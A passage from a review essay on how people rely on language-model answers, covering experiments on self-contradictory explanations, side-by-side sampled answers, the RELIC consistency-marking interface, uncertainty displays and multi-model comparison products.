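The researchers also applied a strict definition of inconsistency, and some of the "consistent" explanations were weak. One supported the claim that more people have visited the moon than the deepest part of the Mariana Trench. It stated that twelve people had walked on the moon and "fewer than 20" had reached the trench. Those statements can all be true, since "fewer than 20" could mean eight, but a careful reader would hardly find them convincing. If cases like this made people suspicious too, the comparison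 understates the effect of a bad explanation.

The most serious gap is that none of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show how contradictions affect the correct-acceptance rate. People might have rejected right answers just as readily, in which case the effect was only general suspicion. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test this, and suggest that right answers may come with contradictions less often. But finding none in 12 explanations doesn't establish that they are rare. If 22% of explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, a set of 12 would still have none about 5% of the time.

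### Adding contradictions to right answers

A later experiment closed most of these gaps. It was the second study in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which mainly examined how people think about language models. In the first study, people who watched a short video presenting the models as companions attributed more mental capacities to them than people who watched other videos or none. The second study, with 604 people, also measured reliance. It reused Theta and the same twelve questions, but varied both whether the answer was right and whether its explanation was consistent, which gave four versions of the response to each question. Each participant answered eight questions and saw each version twice. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the choice of questions can't explain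 the result.

The researchers created most of the contradictions by asking GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in the earlier study, to put one in the middle of the paragraph, where a careful reader would probably catch it and a skimmer would miss it. The model had trouble doing this, and some questions took several attempts.

Participants accepted 85.2% of the answers with consistent explanations and 62.3% of those with inconsistent ones. This 23-point drop is larger than the one in the earlier experiment and confirms that contradictions reduce acceptance. But rejecting more answers did not make participants more accurate. Their accuracy was 45.1% with consistent explanations and 44.9% with inconsistent ones (p = .90).

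The paper's main text lists accuracy among the things that consistency influenced, but its appendix reports no effect on accuracy. The appendix is more reliable here because it contains the numbers.

They also allow a rough estimate of the separate acceptance rates. When half the answers are right, the formula for user accuracy reduces to (Ac + 1 − Aw) / 2, and average acceptance equals (Ac + Aw) / 2. Solving the two equations gives:

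| Explanation | Average acceptance | User accuracy | Ac (estimated) | Aw (estimated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent | 85.2% | 45.1% | 80% | 90% |
| Inconsistent | 62.3% | 44.9% | 57% | 67% |

Both rates fall by about 23 points, though the estimates could be off by a few points because the published averages come from statistical models. The d′ value rises slightly, from about −0.4 to −0.3, but these figures are too rough to establish an improvement. The result looks much more like general suspicion than a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

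One example question is whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. With the correct answer, the inconsistent explanation is that the trip takes about 7 seconds but the food stays in the esophagus for around 30. With the wrong answer, it is that the trip takes about 30 seconds but most studies find about 7. A reader who doesn't know the answer sees the same two numbers both times, so the contradiction gives little help in choosing between them.

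In the earlier experiment, by contrast, the details were right and the main answer was wrong in all three cases. Anyone who noticed the conflict and sided with the details got the question right. Whether noticing a contradiction helps therefore depends on where models tend to make mistakes. Siding with the details is a good rule if the false statement is usually the answer, but it leads people away from correct answers if the false statement is often a supporting detail. Twelve questions and a set of artificial contradictions aren't enough to show which case is more common in ordinary use.

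The 23-point drop may also overstate how strongly people would react to natural contradictions. Half of the responses that each participant saw were inconsistent, so people had many chances to learn what to look for. In the earlier experiment, the 308 participants saw only 155 inconsistent responses in total, or about one in sixteen of the responses they saw. The artificial contradictions were also cruder. To get usable ones, the researchers sometimes told the model to open the contradicting sentence with the words "However it might be". One response contained the claim that gorillas don't have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans, followed by the claim that they might have more than twice as much hair. Readers may have reacted to the wavering tone as well as to the contradiction.

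Other measures support this. In the later experiment, participants spent about 77 seconds on inconsistent responses and 57 on consistent ones, and rated the responses' justification at 4.20 and 5.42 out of 7, respectively. In the earlier experiment, the difference in ratings was less than half as large, and inconsistency had no detectable effect on time. Most participants in that experiment probably did not notice the contradictions, which ChatGPT had produced by itself.

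### Why readers miss contradictions

In 1982, the psychologist Arthur Glenberg and colleagues described an "illusion of knowing", the belief that one has understood a text when one hasn't. Their readers often missed contradictions even though they had been told to look for them, and still rated their understanding highly. Psychologists use the term "comprehension monitoring" for the checking these readers failed to do.

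Checking an explanation for contradictions is harder than it sounds, because a reader has to remember one statement until they reach the other and then work out that both can't be true. If each sentence makes sense on its own, readers can feel they have understood the explanation, and nothing in the text shows them that they missed something.

The wording around the three natural contradictions also makes them easier to miss. The Brazil response calls 213 million people "a significant majority" of 430 million, so a reader who trusts the phrase has no reason to do the division. It also repeats the wrong answer at the end, after the numbers. The response about skin and lungs puts 64% and 83% close together, but adds that the figure for the lungs is relative to their tissue and function. That qualification means very little, but it sounds like a reason to disregard the larger number. The response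 about mammals starts with the platypus as the only exception and ends with all monotremes, a group that also includes echidnas. That conclusion is true but doesn't answer the question.

Fluent writing therefore makes claims seem connected even when the facts don't support the connection. This probably explains some of the high ratings for contradictory explanations.

### Noticing a contradiction and accepting the answer anyway

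Acceptance rates alone can't show how many people missed the contradictions, because someone can notice one and still accept the answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured noticing and acceptance separately. They showed 800 online workers one item each, consisting of an image and a short scenario, a model's verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. In some items, they had edited the reasoning to contain a contradiction. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how much they agreed with the verdict.

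Among readers whose item contained a contradiction, 69.0% reported an error, compared with 15.5% of those who saw clean reasoning. This corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, far better than people did at telling Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. Readers can find contradictions reasonably well when asked to look, though almost a third missed them in a single short text.

Agreement with the verdict changed much less, averaging 4.21 out of 7 with consistent reasoning and 3.52 with contradictory reasoning. The small change is partly reasonable, because people have their own moral views, and a bad argument for a verdict they already hold is no reason to give it up. The same applies to factual questions, since a right answer can come with a faulty explanation.

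These figures help to interpret the seven in ten who accepted Theta's contradicted answers. Suppose that people who missed the contradiction accepted the answer as often as they would with a consistent explanation, 83.3% of the time. Let n be the share who noticed, and a the share of those who accepted anyway. Then

69.7% = (1 − n) × 83.3% + n × a

If everyone who noticed rejected the answer, a is zero and n is about 16%, its lowest possible value. If people noticed as often as Park's participants did, n is 69% and a is about 64%, so about 44% of all readers would have seen the problem and accepted the answer anyway. The true values are somewhere between these. This matters for design because pointing out contradictions could help people who missed them, but would do much less for people who had already seen them and accepted the answer anyway.

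Participants' written answers suggest that the share who noticed was nearer the low end. In the exit questionnaire, 19 people said they had answered differently from Theta because a response contradicted itself. If the questions were assigned at random, about 140 people saw at least one of the three contradictory responses, so the 19 would be roughly 14% of them. More people may have noticed without mentioning it, especially if they accepted Theta's answer, because the exit question covered only answers that differed from Theta's.

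### What makes people look harder

Tone affects whether people report errors, even when they are looking for them. Park and colleagues randomly gave the reasoning a hedged, neutral or confident tone by changing words such as "might" and "definitely". Compared with a neutral tone, a confident one cut the odds that a participant would report an error by about 39%, but it had no detectable effect on agreement with the verdict or on trust. A designer who measured only agreement and trust would therefore miss the drop in error reports.

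Layout also affects how well people find errors, and their preferences are a poor guide to which layout helps. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people examine reasoning in six formats. They inserted errors into some of it, including premises that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in plain step-by-step text. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning. This may be because visible structure makes reasoning look organized without bringing conflicting statements closer together.

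Longer text makes the task harder still. People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) said models' reasoning was too long and repetitive for them to form a clear picture of it. They had particular trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or went back to an earlier point. Such text contains many conflicting statements, most of which the model has withdrawn, so the reader has to keep track of which ones still apply. Theta's explanations were a single paragraph, so the seven-in-ten figure may well be optimistic for a response several pages long.

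People are also less critical of faulty reasoning when they believe a person wrote it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants rated the logic of comments, some of which contained fallacies. Fallacious comments scored 0.42 points lower than sound ones when labeled as written by a person, 1.28 points lower when labeled as written by AI, and 1.47 points lower in the control condition. The AI label therefore didn't make participants more critical than they were in the control condition.

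The videos in the experiment by Chen and colleagues did not produce a similar pattern. The companion video did not make people more lenient toward Theta, and overall acceptance was between 74% and 77% in all four groups. The video that had an effect explained language models as machines that predict the next word. People who had watched it accepted 57% of the answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with about 64% in the other groups, but they accepted answers with consistent explanations no less often. The video, which was less than five minutes long, had apparently made them more sensitive to contradictions without making them more suspicious of everything. However, right answers in that experiment came with contradictions as often as wrong ones did, so this sensitivity did not help people get the questions right.

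## Two or three sampled answers shown together

Someone who asks a question once can't see whether the model would give a conflicting answer if asked again. An interface could reveal this by showing several sampled answers side by side. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 252 people, using text from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

### Five ways that two responses can differ

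Before the experiment, the researchers looked at how ChatGPT's responses differ in practice. They took 20 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and collected four responses to each. Two came from asking the question twice. A third followed a reworded version of the question, and a fourth followed the query "Is it a correct answer?" They compared these responses in three pairs per question, or 60 pairs in all, and sorted the differences into five types:

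- **Main answer.** The answers differ, and so do the supporting details. One response named China as the large country that spends the most on international tourism, and the other named the United States.
- **Detail volume.** The answers match, but one response has more supporting details.
- **Detail content.** The answers match, but the details are different. On why Americans drink so much coffee, one response covered morning rituals and the other covered the colonial period.
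- **Detail expansion.** The answers and details match, but one response goes further into a detail. Both responses in one pair stated that gluten-free products lack nutrients, and only one mentioned added sugars and fats.
- **Paraphrasing.** The content is the same and the wording differs.

Paraphrasing was the most common type. Lee and colleagues call all five types "inconsistencies", but only the first always involves statements that can't all be true. Morning rituals and colonial history, for example, can both explain the coffee. Only the pairs that came from asking the same question twice show plain disagreement between samples, since a model that changes its answer after being asked "Is it a correct answer?" is reversing its earlier answer.

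The experiment used conflicting main answers, along with paraphrases, so that passages giving the same answer would not be identical.

### One question in fourteen arrangements

The researchers asked every participant which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Only about 20% of people in a pilot knew or guessed the answer, the United Kingdom. The researchers asked ChatGPT repeatedly until they had one passage naming the United Kingdom and one naming Germany. They cut both to 180 words or fewer and matched the details, so that each passage stressed the role of universities but named institutions in its own country. ChatGPT then paraphrased both, which gave three right passages and three wrong ones.

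Participants first gave their own answer. They then read one, two or three passages from an assistant named Infomigo and answered three questions about the text. They could not search for information. They then rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale. Counting the order of the passages, there are 2 ways to show one passage, 4 ways to show two and 8 ways to show three. Eighteen participants read each of these 14 arrangements.

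People rated the AI lower when its passages conflicted. After adjusting for factors such as the reader's age and initial confidence, the estimated change in the rating was −0.16 (regression coefficient β, 95% interval −0.23 to −0.09). The drop was slightly larger with two passages (−0.18) than with three (−0.13).

The paper describes the coefficients as standard deviations, but the intervals are too narrow for that. With 144 people seeing conflicting passages and 108 seeing consistent ones, a difference in standard deviations would have an interval of roughly ±0.25, but the published one is ±0.07. The numbers fit much better if the researchers rescaled every outcome to run from 0 to 1. In that case, a conflict would have lowered the AI's rating by about one point on the seven-point scale.

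### What the comprehension score measures

Inconsistency improved comprehension by about 13 percentage points (β = +0.13 on a 0-to-1 scale). Comprehension is the share of the three questions that a participant answered correctly. Question 1 asked for the main answer, question 2 about a detail that varied with it, and question 3 about a detail that was the same in every passage.

This score doesn't measure error detection, because nobody had to say whether a passage was wrong. It isn't purely a measure of reading either, because the researchers marked question 1 against the true answer. Someone who read a single passage about Germany, understood it perfectly and answered "Germany" got the question wrong. Someone who saw one passage of each kind and picked between them at random would have had a 50% chance of being right.

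In the raw averages, people with conflicting passages scored about the same as people with consistent ones. The 13-point benefit appears only after adjusting for the share of passages that were right. This adjustment is a problem because passages conflict exactly when the share of right ones is a third, a half or two thirds, so participants who saw the same share never differed in whether their passages conflicted. Because the regression has a separate term for people who saw only right passages, it in effect compares people with conflicting passages to people who saw only wrong ones. A positive coefficient is unsurprising, since people with conflicting passages had seen the right answer at least once and that helps.

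Lee and colleagues found a benefit (+0.11) with two passages, but the same problem applies because two conflicting passages are always evenly split. Three passages allow a fairer comparison between people who saw the same majority answer with and without a dissenting passage. In that comparison, inconsistency had no detectable effect on comprehension.

The researchers suggest the difference arises because two conflicting passages are a manageable challenge that makes people read more closely, while three are too much to compare. Several participants wrote that the conflict had made them stop and think. But closer reading should also have improved scores on question 3, the only question whose answer didn't depend on which passages people got. Inconsistency improved scores on questions 1 and 2 but had no significant effect on question 3. The simpler explanation is that people benefited mostly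 from having a correct passage on the screen.

### How often people followed the passages

The switch fraction is better evidence about reliance. The table covers people who first answered incorrectly and then saw mostly correct passages, and people who first answered correctly and then saw mostly incorrect ones.

| Passages shown | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
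| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two, agreeing | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three, agreeing | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| All of the above | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three, split two to one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When people saw no conflicting passages, almost all of them adopted the AI's answer, right or wrong. A dissenting passage lowered the switch fraction by about 24 points when the majority was right and by about 26 points when it was wrong. This looks like general caution, with no sign that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Among only those who read three passages, the drops were about 21 and 20 points, which leads to the same conclusion.

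The groups are very small, though. The 26-point drop compares 19 people with 16 and has a standard error of about 13 points. The difference between the two drops has a standard error of about 15 points, so the true effect on wrong answers could be much larger or much smaller than the effect on right ones. The experiment provides no evidence that users got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't rule out a useful improvement.

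The 16 people in the bottom right cell had the best chance of resisting, because they had started with the right answer and one of the three passages confirmed it. Even so, 11 of them gave up that answer after reading the passages.

These rates are far above the 34% and 20% that Berger and colleagues found across their ten datasets, probably in part because few participants knew much about Nobel prizes and none could look anything up. The wording of the task may also have contributed. Question 1 was presented as a reading test right after the passages, so some people who answered "Germany" may have been reporting what they had read without believing it. The drop after a conflict is harder to explain that way, but the 95% probably overstates how many people were persuaded.

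The table has no row for two conflicting passages, because a tie has no majority to follow. Lee and colleagues therefore have no measure of reliance for this display, which is the one they recommend.

### What readers did with a conflict

Participants' comments suggest why a conflict didn't help them choose. Many noticed it and concluded that the AI didn't understand the subject. One asked, "How do you know which one is accurate?" Others still trusted the AI somewhat because the reasoning in each passage seemed sound. Some thought the AI had become confused or had retrieved bad information. Few seem to have realized that a model picks words partly at random.

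People who noticed the conflict used different cues to settle it. Some chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, which was unlikely to help because the same model had written all the passages and the researchers had matched their details. Others chose the passage that fit what they already believed, which helps only people whose beliefs were right to begin with. When shown three passages, many chose the answer that appeared most often. One participant felt confident because Germany "came out twice".

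Voting couldn't help in this experiment, because the researchers had made the majority wrong as often as it was right. It makes more sense in ordinary use. If a model is right 90% of the time on every question and its samples are independent, a two-to-one majority on a question with two possible answers is also right 90% of the time. Real models are less accurate on some questions than others, and their samples split mostly on those questions, so the actual figure would be lower. Users of AI advice seem to vote in other settings too. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes agreement among several AI agents as a shortcut to trust on factual tasks, and in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) a near-even split among five AI advisers undermined people's decisions.

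When two sampled answers conflict, there is no majority to follow. At most one is right, and because both came from the same random process, each is equally likely to be wrong. A user with no other information therefore has at most a 50% chance of choosing correctly, however accurate the model is overall. A warning attached to the model's most common answer is different, because that answer can still be the most likely to be right. People who see two conflicting passages can learn that they need to check, but not what to believe, and participants in this experiment had no way of checking.

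Putting a wrong passage first also lowered scores on question 1 (β = −0.25, which would be about 25 percentage points on a 0-to-1 scale). An interface that lists samples in random order would thus arbitrarily favor one answer.

### From 50% to 98% accuracy

Half of the passages in the experiment were wrong, so Lee and colleagues simulated results for more accurate models. For each accuracy from 50% to 98%, in two-point steps, they resampled their participants until the mix of right and wrong passages matched that accuracy. They repeated this 500 times at each level and compared readers of two or three passages with readers of one.

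Showing several passages lowered the AI's perceived capacity at every accuracy level. The drop shrank as accuracy rose with two passages but hardly changed with three. Comprehension was slightly better with two passages than with one at every accuracy level, and the gap widened as accuracy rose. It was worse with three passages, although the difference approached zero near 100% accuracy.

The growing benefit of two passages can't come from inconsistency, because conflicts become rare as models improve. If each passage is independently right with probability p, two passages conflict with probability 2p(1 − p) and three with probability 3p(1 − p).

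| Model accuracy | Two passages conflict | Three passages conflict | Majority of three is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% | 48% | 90% |
| 90% | 18% | 27% | 97% |
| 98% | 4% | 6% | 99.9% |

At 98% accuracy, about 96% of the simulated two-passage readers saw two correct passages and no conflict. The two-passage group's advantage must therefore come almost entirely from the 18 real participants who read two correct passages and did somewhat better than the 18 who read one. Reading the same facts twice may have helped them, or the difference may be due to chance, and resampling the same 36 people hundreds of times can't show which.

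The last column shows that three passages should have become more helpful as accuracy rose, because most readers would have seen mostly correct passages. Lee and colleagues noticed that this didn't happen and suggest that people given three passages began to skim.

They recommend showing one answer when a model is more than 90% accurate and two when it is less accurate. They argue that a very accurate model seldom needs checking, and that extra samples would expose people to false answers they would otherwise not have seen. This is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the simulated comprehension scores, in which showing two passages had the largest advantage at high accuracy. The 90% threshold is also a judgment, and the right threshold depends partly on what users lose by doubting right answers.

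It is also optimistic to assume that samples are independent. A model can repeat the same error across samples, which leaves readers no conflict to notice. Of the 16 people in the experiment who began with the right answer and then saw two or three wrong passages that agreed with each other, 15 abandoned their answer.

### Ten answers from GPT-4

Later experiments with whole answers are smaller and provide more evidence about opinions than about errors. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) had 19 people each work on one of four questions in three conditions: with one GPT-4 answer, with ten answers, and with ten answers in which software highlighted similar sentences in the same color. The highlighting method comes from *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024), which tested it on tasks such as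 rewriting emails and comparing models.

The number of answers had no significant effect on ratings of trust, workload or how human the system seemed. This is weak evidence that ten answers make no difference, because only four or five people worked on each question, nearly all were graduate students, and the ratings did not measure whether anyone rejected a wrong answer.

In the interviews, several people treated agreement among the answers as proof. After seeing ten answers that all reached the same conclusion about whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, one participant said they wouldn't check Google, and another inferred that the model was drawing on a reliable source. Repetition also made some users more confident in the think-aloud sessions run by Kim and colleagues.

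Participants reacted differently when the answers disagreed. One person who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who asked who invented the light bulb, took the variety as a sign of broad knowledge. On a question about work-life balance, one participant trusted the system more with ten answers because they could always find something to approve of. Showing more samples may therefore increase reliance if people can pick the answer they like.

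Variety is weak evidence of error on open questions like that one, and it may not come from randomness in the model. *Ask Again* (2026), which measured how often three web-based AI systems repeated their answers in July 2026, notes that a deployed system's answers may also differ because of the web pages it retrieves or tests the provider is running.

Swoopes and colleagues ask what would happen if the model gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. This happens with the logic puzzle in their study. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs, so only Clarissa can have an elder brother. Of the ten GPT-4 answers that the paper reproduces, eight start by naming Keira and two by naming Clarissa, so a reader who chose the most common opening answer would be wrong.

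The explanations give better clues than the vote. Five of the eight answers that start with Keira later state that her brother must be younger than she is, which contradicts their opening. The two that start with Clarissa contain no such contradiction. Someone who discarded every self-contradictory answer would be left with three for Keira and two for Clarissa, a much closer split and a good reason to work the puzzle out. Checking the answers this way would take patience, however, and participants had four minutes to read all ten.

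### Alternatives and uncertainty marks

A display can also show alternatives without sampling more whole answers. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked 18 marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in data analyses produced by Llama-3.1-70B. Participants read step-by-step descriptions of each analysis. For half of the tasks, each step also came with two other methods the AI could have used.

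The results depended on the task. In one, the AI was supposed to find the best price in a range but tested only one price. Eight of nine people who saw only the steps spotted this, compared with four of nine who also saw alternatives. Virk and Liu think technical alternatives distracted people from a simple mistake. On four of the eight tasks, however, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin, even though those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Simply seeing that the AI had made choices may have prompted people to question them. These results are only suggestive, because each condition had nine people per task.

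Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed people a single answer with the model's uncertainty marked on it. The marks came from word probabilities or the model's own estimates, not from comparing sampled answers. The 192 participants each answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was right on half of them. Shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. A score for each reasoning step didn't increase agreement, but it led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer links, perhaps because they relied on the scores instead of checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

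## Marking the claims on which samples differ

Few people will read ten answers to one question, so an interface can show one answer, compare it with the others, and mark where they differ. Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) built such an interface, *RELIC*, for long answers such as biographies, where some statements may be right and others wrong.

They began by watching five people check GPT-3's answers by generating more of them. Nobody generated more than five per question, and one person said that, given ten, they would read three picked at random. Four of the five also looked at the probabilities the model had assigned to individual words, but didn't think these were enough to judge an answer by. A low probability for "footballer" may only mean that the model could just as well have written "football player".

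### How RELIC works

The system goes from a prompt to a marked-up answer in five steps:

1. The model answers the same prompt about 20 times. One answer goes on the screen, and the others serve as evidence.
2. A language model splits the displayed answer into short claims. One sentence about the footballer Rodrigo Hernández becomes five claims, covering his nationality, profession, position, club and league.
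3. Software turns each claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?", and looks for the answer in every other sample. It groups answers that mean the same thing and compares each group with the displayed claim. "Portuguese" contradicts "Spanish", while "European" is neutral.
4. A small bar above each key word shows how many samples support it (blue) or contradict it (orange). Empty space stands for samples that don't mention the point.
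5. Clicking on a bar opens a list of the alternatives, with the number of samples behind each one and the sentences they come from. Users can also select text that the software failed to mark, or edit the answer and get new bars.

Only the orange part of a bar shows an inconsistency. Empty space means other samples left the point out, which is common in biographies because the model has many facts to choose from.

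### How well the marks predict errors

Cheng and colleagues tested the support scores on 338 biographies written by InstructGPT and ChatGPT, in which annotators had labeled each claim as true or false. The average AUROC was 0.86 for InstructGPT and 0.76 for ChatGPT. In this test, a language model judged directly whether each sample supported a claim, so the results don't show how well the question-and-answer step behind the bars works.

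In ChatGPT's biographies, an average of 63% of the other samples supported each true claim and 28% supported each false one, so many true claims look doubtful. The average biography had about 20 true claims and 11 false ones. As a rough illustration, if the scores for true and false claims followed normal curves of equal width, a user who deleted the least-supported claims until about nine of the false ones (80%) were gone would also delete about nine of the true ones (43%).

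The researchers also read the 300 claims with the most support among those that annotators had labeled false. Of these, 172 were actually true. The other 128 were real errors that the model tended to repeat, such as a birth year of 1977 for the actor Chadwick Boseman, who was born in 1976. RELIC would show many of these errors in blue. Repeated errors are also common in shorter answers. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), all samples had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset. A display of disagreement would leave those answers unmarked.

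### Ten people and one biography

In the user study, ten people used RELIC to check and correct a biography of the designer Don Featherstone. They all said they would never ask an ordinary chatbot the same question several times to compare the answers. With RELIC, they were more willing to look at other samples. Nine found the bars and lists of alternatives the most useful feature.

Participants agreed that the number of supporting samples was the most important cue, but they interpreted it differently. Two would remove anything that most samples left out, while another would keep minor details as long as no sample contradicted them. Some made doubtful claims vaguer. For example, one participant changed the year of an award from 2007 to "2000s" because every date in the samples was after 2000. This protects against a wrong date, but not against an award the model invented.

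Featherstone's birthplace shows how the bars can mislead. The displayed answer, Leominster, Massachusetts, had strong support, and only one sample gave the correct answer, Worcester. One participant became suspicious because Worcester also appeared in the name of a school, and shortened the claim to "born in Massachusetts". Someone who followed the majority would have kept the error. Another participant enjoyed editing the text until the orange bars turned blue, but that only makes the text agree with the other samples, which may be wrong.

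The study can't show whether RELIC reduces overreliance. Nobody did the task without the system, and everyone worked on the same text. The researchers also didn't report how many false claims people kept or how many true ones they deleted, so we can't calculate correct-acceptance or wrong-acceptance rates. The participants had just watched a demonstration and knew that their job was to look for errors. They rated the system's ease of use 5.7 out of 7, but their confidence when using it only 4.6. Cheng and colleagues write that they still need to study how the display affects people's decisions.

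### Scores for answers, reasoning steps and words

The experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues on hard medical questions does measure acceptance. It compared four groups of 48 people, who all read the same GPT-4o-mini responses:

- One group saw no uncertainty scores.
- One saw a single score for the whole answer, drawn as a bar.
- One saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
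- One saw the text with uncertain words shaded in red.

None of the scores came from comparing samples, so the experiment tests ways to display uncertainty. Better scores might have led to different results.

The paper gives two slightly different sets of acceptance rates. The table below uses the set from the main text, which fits the paper's overall averages better, and adds d′ calculated from those rates.

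| Display | Right answers accepted (Ac) | Wrong answers accepted (Aw) | d′ | User accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No scores | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | 61.7% |
| Score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | 64.8% |

No display lowered acceptance of wrong answers. Shading words raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by about the same amount (5.9 and 5.6 points), so people became more willing to agree in general. The slightly higher d′ in that row is weak evidence of better discrimination, because the increase disappears when d′ is calculated from the paper's other set of rates. The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

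The scores seemed to affect which answers people checked. Participants who saw a score for each argument searched the web for about 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. People who saw neither scores nor shaded words showed no significant difference of this kind. Designers would want this effect, but the group with scores also checked less overall, opening links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people without scores. They were also less confident in their own answers, though no less accurate.

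The results were probably poor partly because the scores were uninformative. The researchers deliberately kept overconfident scores because current models produce them. They also balanced the questions between high and low uncertainty. If they did this separately for right and wrong answers, the scores couldn't have helped anyone tell the two apart. The questions were also hard. One participant who reported careful web searches and high confidence got only half of them right.

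### Less trust but no more editing

Marking up an answer can change what people say about a model without changing how they use its text. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that checks an answer against scientific papers instead of other samples. The interface splits the answer and the papers into claims, then shows which of the answer's claims the papers support and which relevant claims from the papers the answer omits.

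Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a model had written about Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, a simpler interface that linked sentences in the model's answers to passages in the papers. Trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler interface (p = .015). Reliance, measured as the similarity between the final text and the draft (1 means no edits), averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler interface (p = .31).

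If the study had measured only trust, the results would have suggested that PaperTrail made people more careful. However, similarity to the draft is a crude measure of overreliance. Someone who checks every claim and finds nothing wrong gets the same score as someone who never reads the draft, and correcting one false number hardly changes the score. The sample was also so small that the study could have missed a drop of five or ten points in similarity.

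Participants' comments suggest why lower trust might not lead to more editing. Over half mentioned the roughly 20-minute time limit, and several complained that the system was slow. One wrote that they depended on the AI more because they had so little time. PaperTrail also scored lower on usability, and one person found it cluttered on a laptop screen. With the simpler interface, people who trusted the model more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57 between trust and reliance), but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06.

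### Marking contradictions within one response

RELIC's approach could be adapted to find internal contradictions by comparing the claims in a response with each other, but the number of pairs grows faster than the number of claims. A ChatGPT biography in the RELIC test had about 35 claims, which makes 35 × 34 / 2 = 595 pairs. If the software wrongly reported a contradiction in 1% of them, users would see about six false alarms per biography.

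Comparing pairs would also miss some real contradictions. ChatGPT's answer about Brazil includes the claims that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, that Brazil has about 213 million people, and that the continent has about 430 million. Any two of these claims can be true together, so the contradiction appears only when all three are compared. Splitting the text into short claims makes it harder to find because it separates the two population figures.

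*Graphing the Truth* (2025) describes a tool that plots each claim in a response by how well a source document supports it and how close the two are in meaning. The tool uses color and position to separate reliable claims from suspicious or unsupported ones. The paper mentions that early feedback from reviewers was encouraging, but this feedback is weak evidence about whether users would reject more wrong answers.

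ChatProtect, which Cheng and colleagues mention as related work, resolves contradictions among sampled responses automatically. Users don't have to judge the contradictions themselves, but this helps only if the software corrects the false statement. Suppose a program removed the contradiction in the Brazil response by raising Brazil's population to 300 million. The explanation would be consistent, but the answer would still be wrong, and users would have lost their only clue to the error. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that more people would accept the wrong answer.

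Kim's results also suggest how much marking contradictions could help. If nearly everyone who accepted a contradicted answer had missed the contradiction, marking it could cut acceptance from about 70% to almost zero. But if people noticed contradictions as often as Park's participants did, marking every one would cut acceptance by only about six percentage points. Both estimates assume that people react to a marked contradiction as they do to one they find themselves.

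An experiment could narrow this range by showing the same responses with and without highlighting. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) uses a similar design to compare ways of presenting reasoning. Each of its 125 students used one of four interfaces to review ten explanations of math problems, some containing deliberate errors. A test of highlighting would also need to include right answers with contradictory explanations, as Chen and colleagues' experiment did.

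### Products that compare several models

Some companies now sell tools that compare answers from different models. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, announced a feature called Council for the company's research assistant. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report on the same question, and a third model summarizes where the reports agree, where they differ and what only one of them contains. According to Microsoft's instructions, which call the feature Model Council, it was available only to customers in an early-access program as of August 2026.

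Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a feature called Model Council. According to *Perplexity Launches Model Council to Cross Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*, from AiNews, the feature sends a question to three models, and another model combines their answers. The combined answer shows where the models differ, but the combining model also resolves differences where it can. *The Star Chamber*, a Mozilla.ai page, describes a tool for programmers that has several models review code and reports which problems they agree on.

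These products do the comparing for the user, as RELIC does, and different models are less likely to repeat the same error than samples from one model. But two reports can't show degrees of support for a claim as twenty samples can. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of yes/no questions and make errors independently. They agree on 82% of questions, and the shared answer is then right about 99% of the time. On the other 18%, the user learns only that the point needs checking, as with two conflicting samples. Real models share some errors, so their agreement is less reassuring than in this example.

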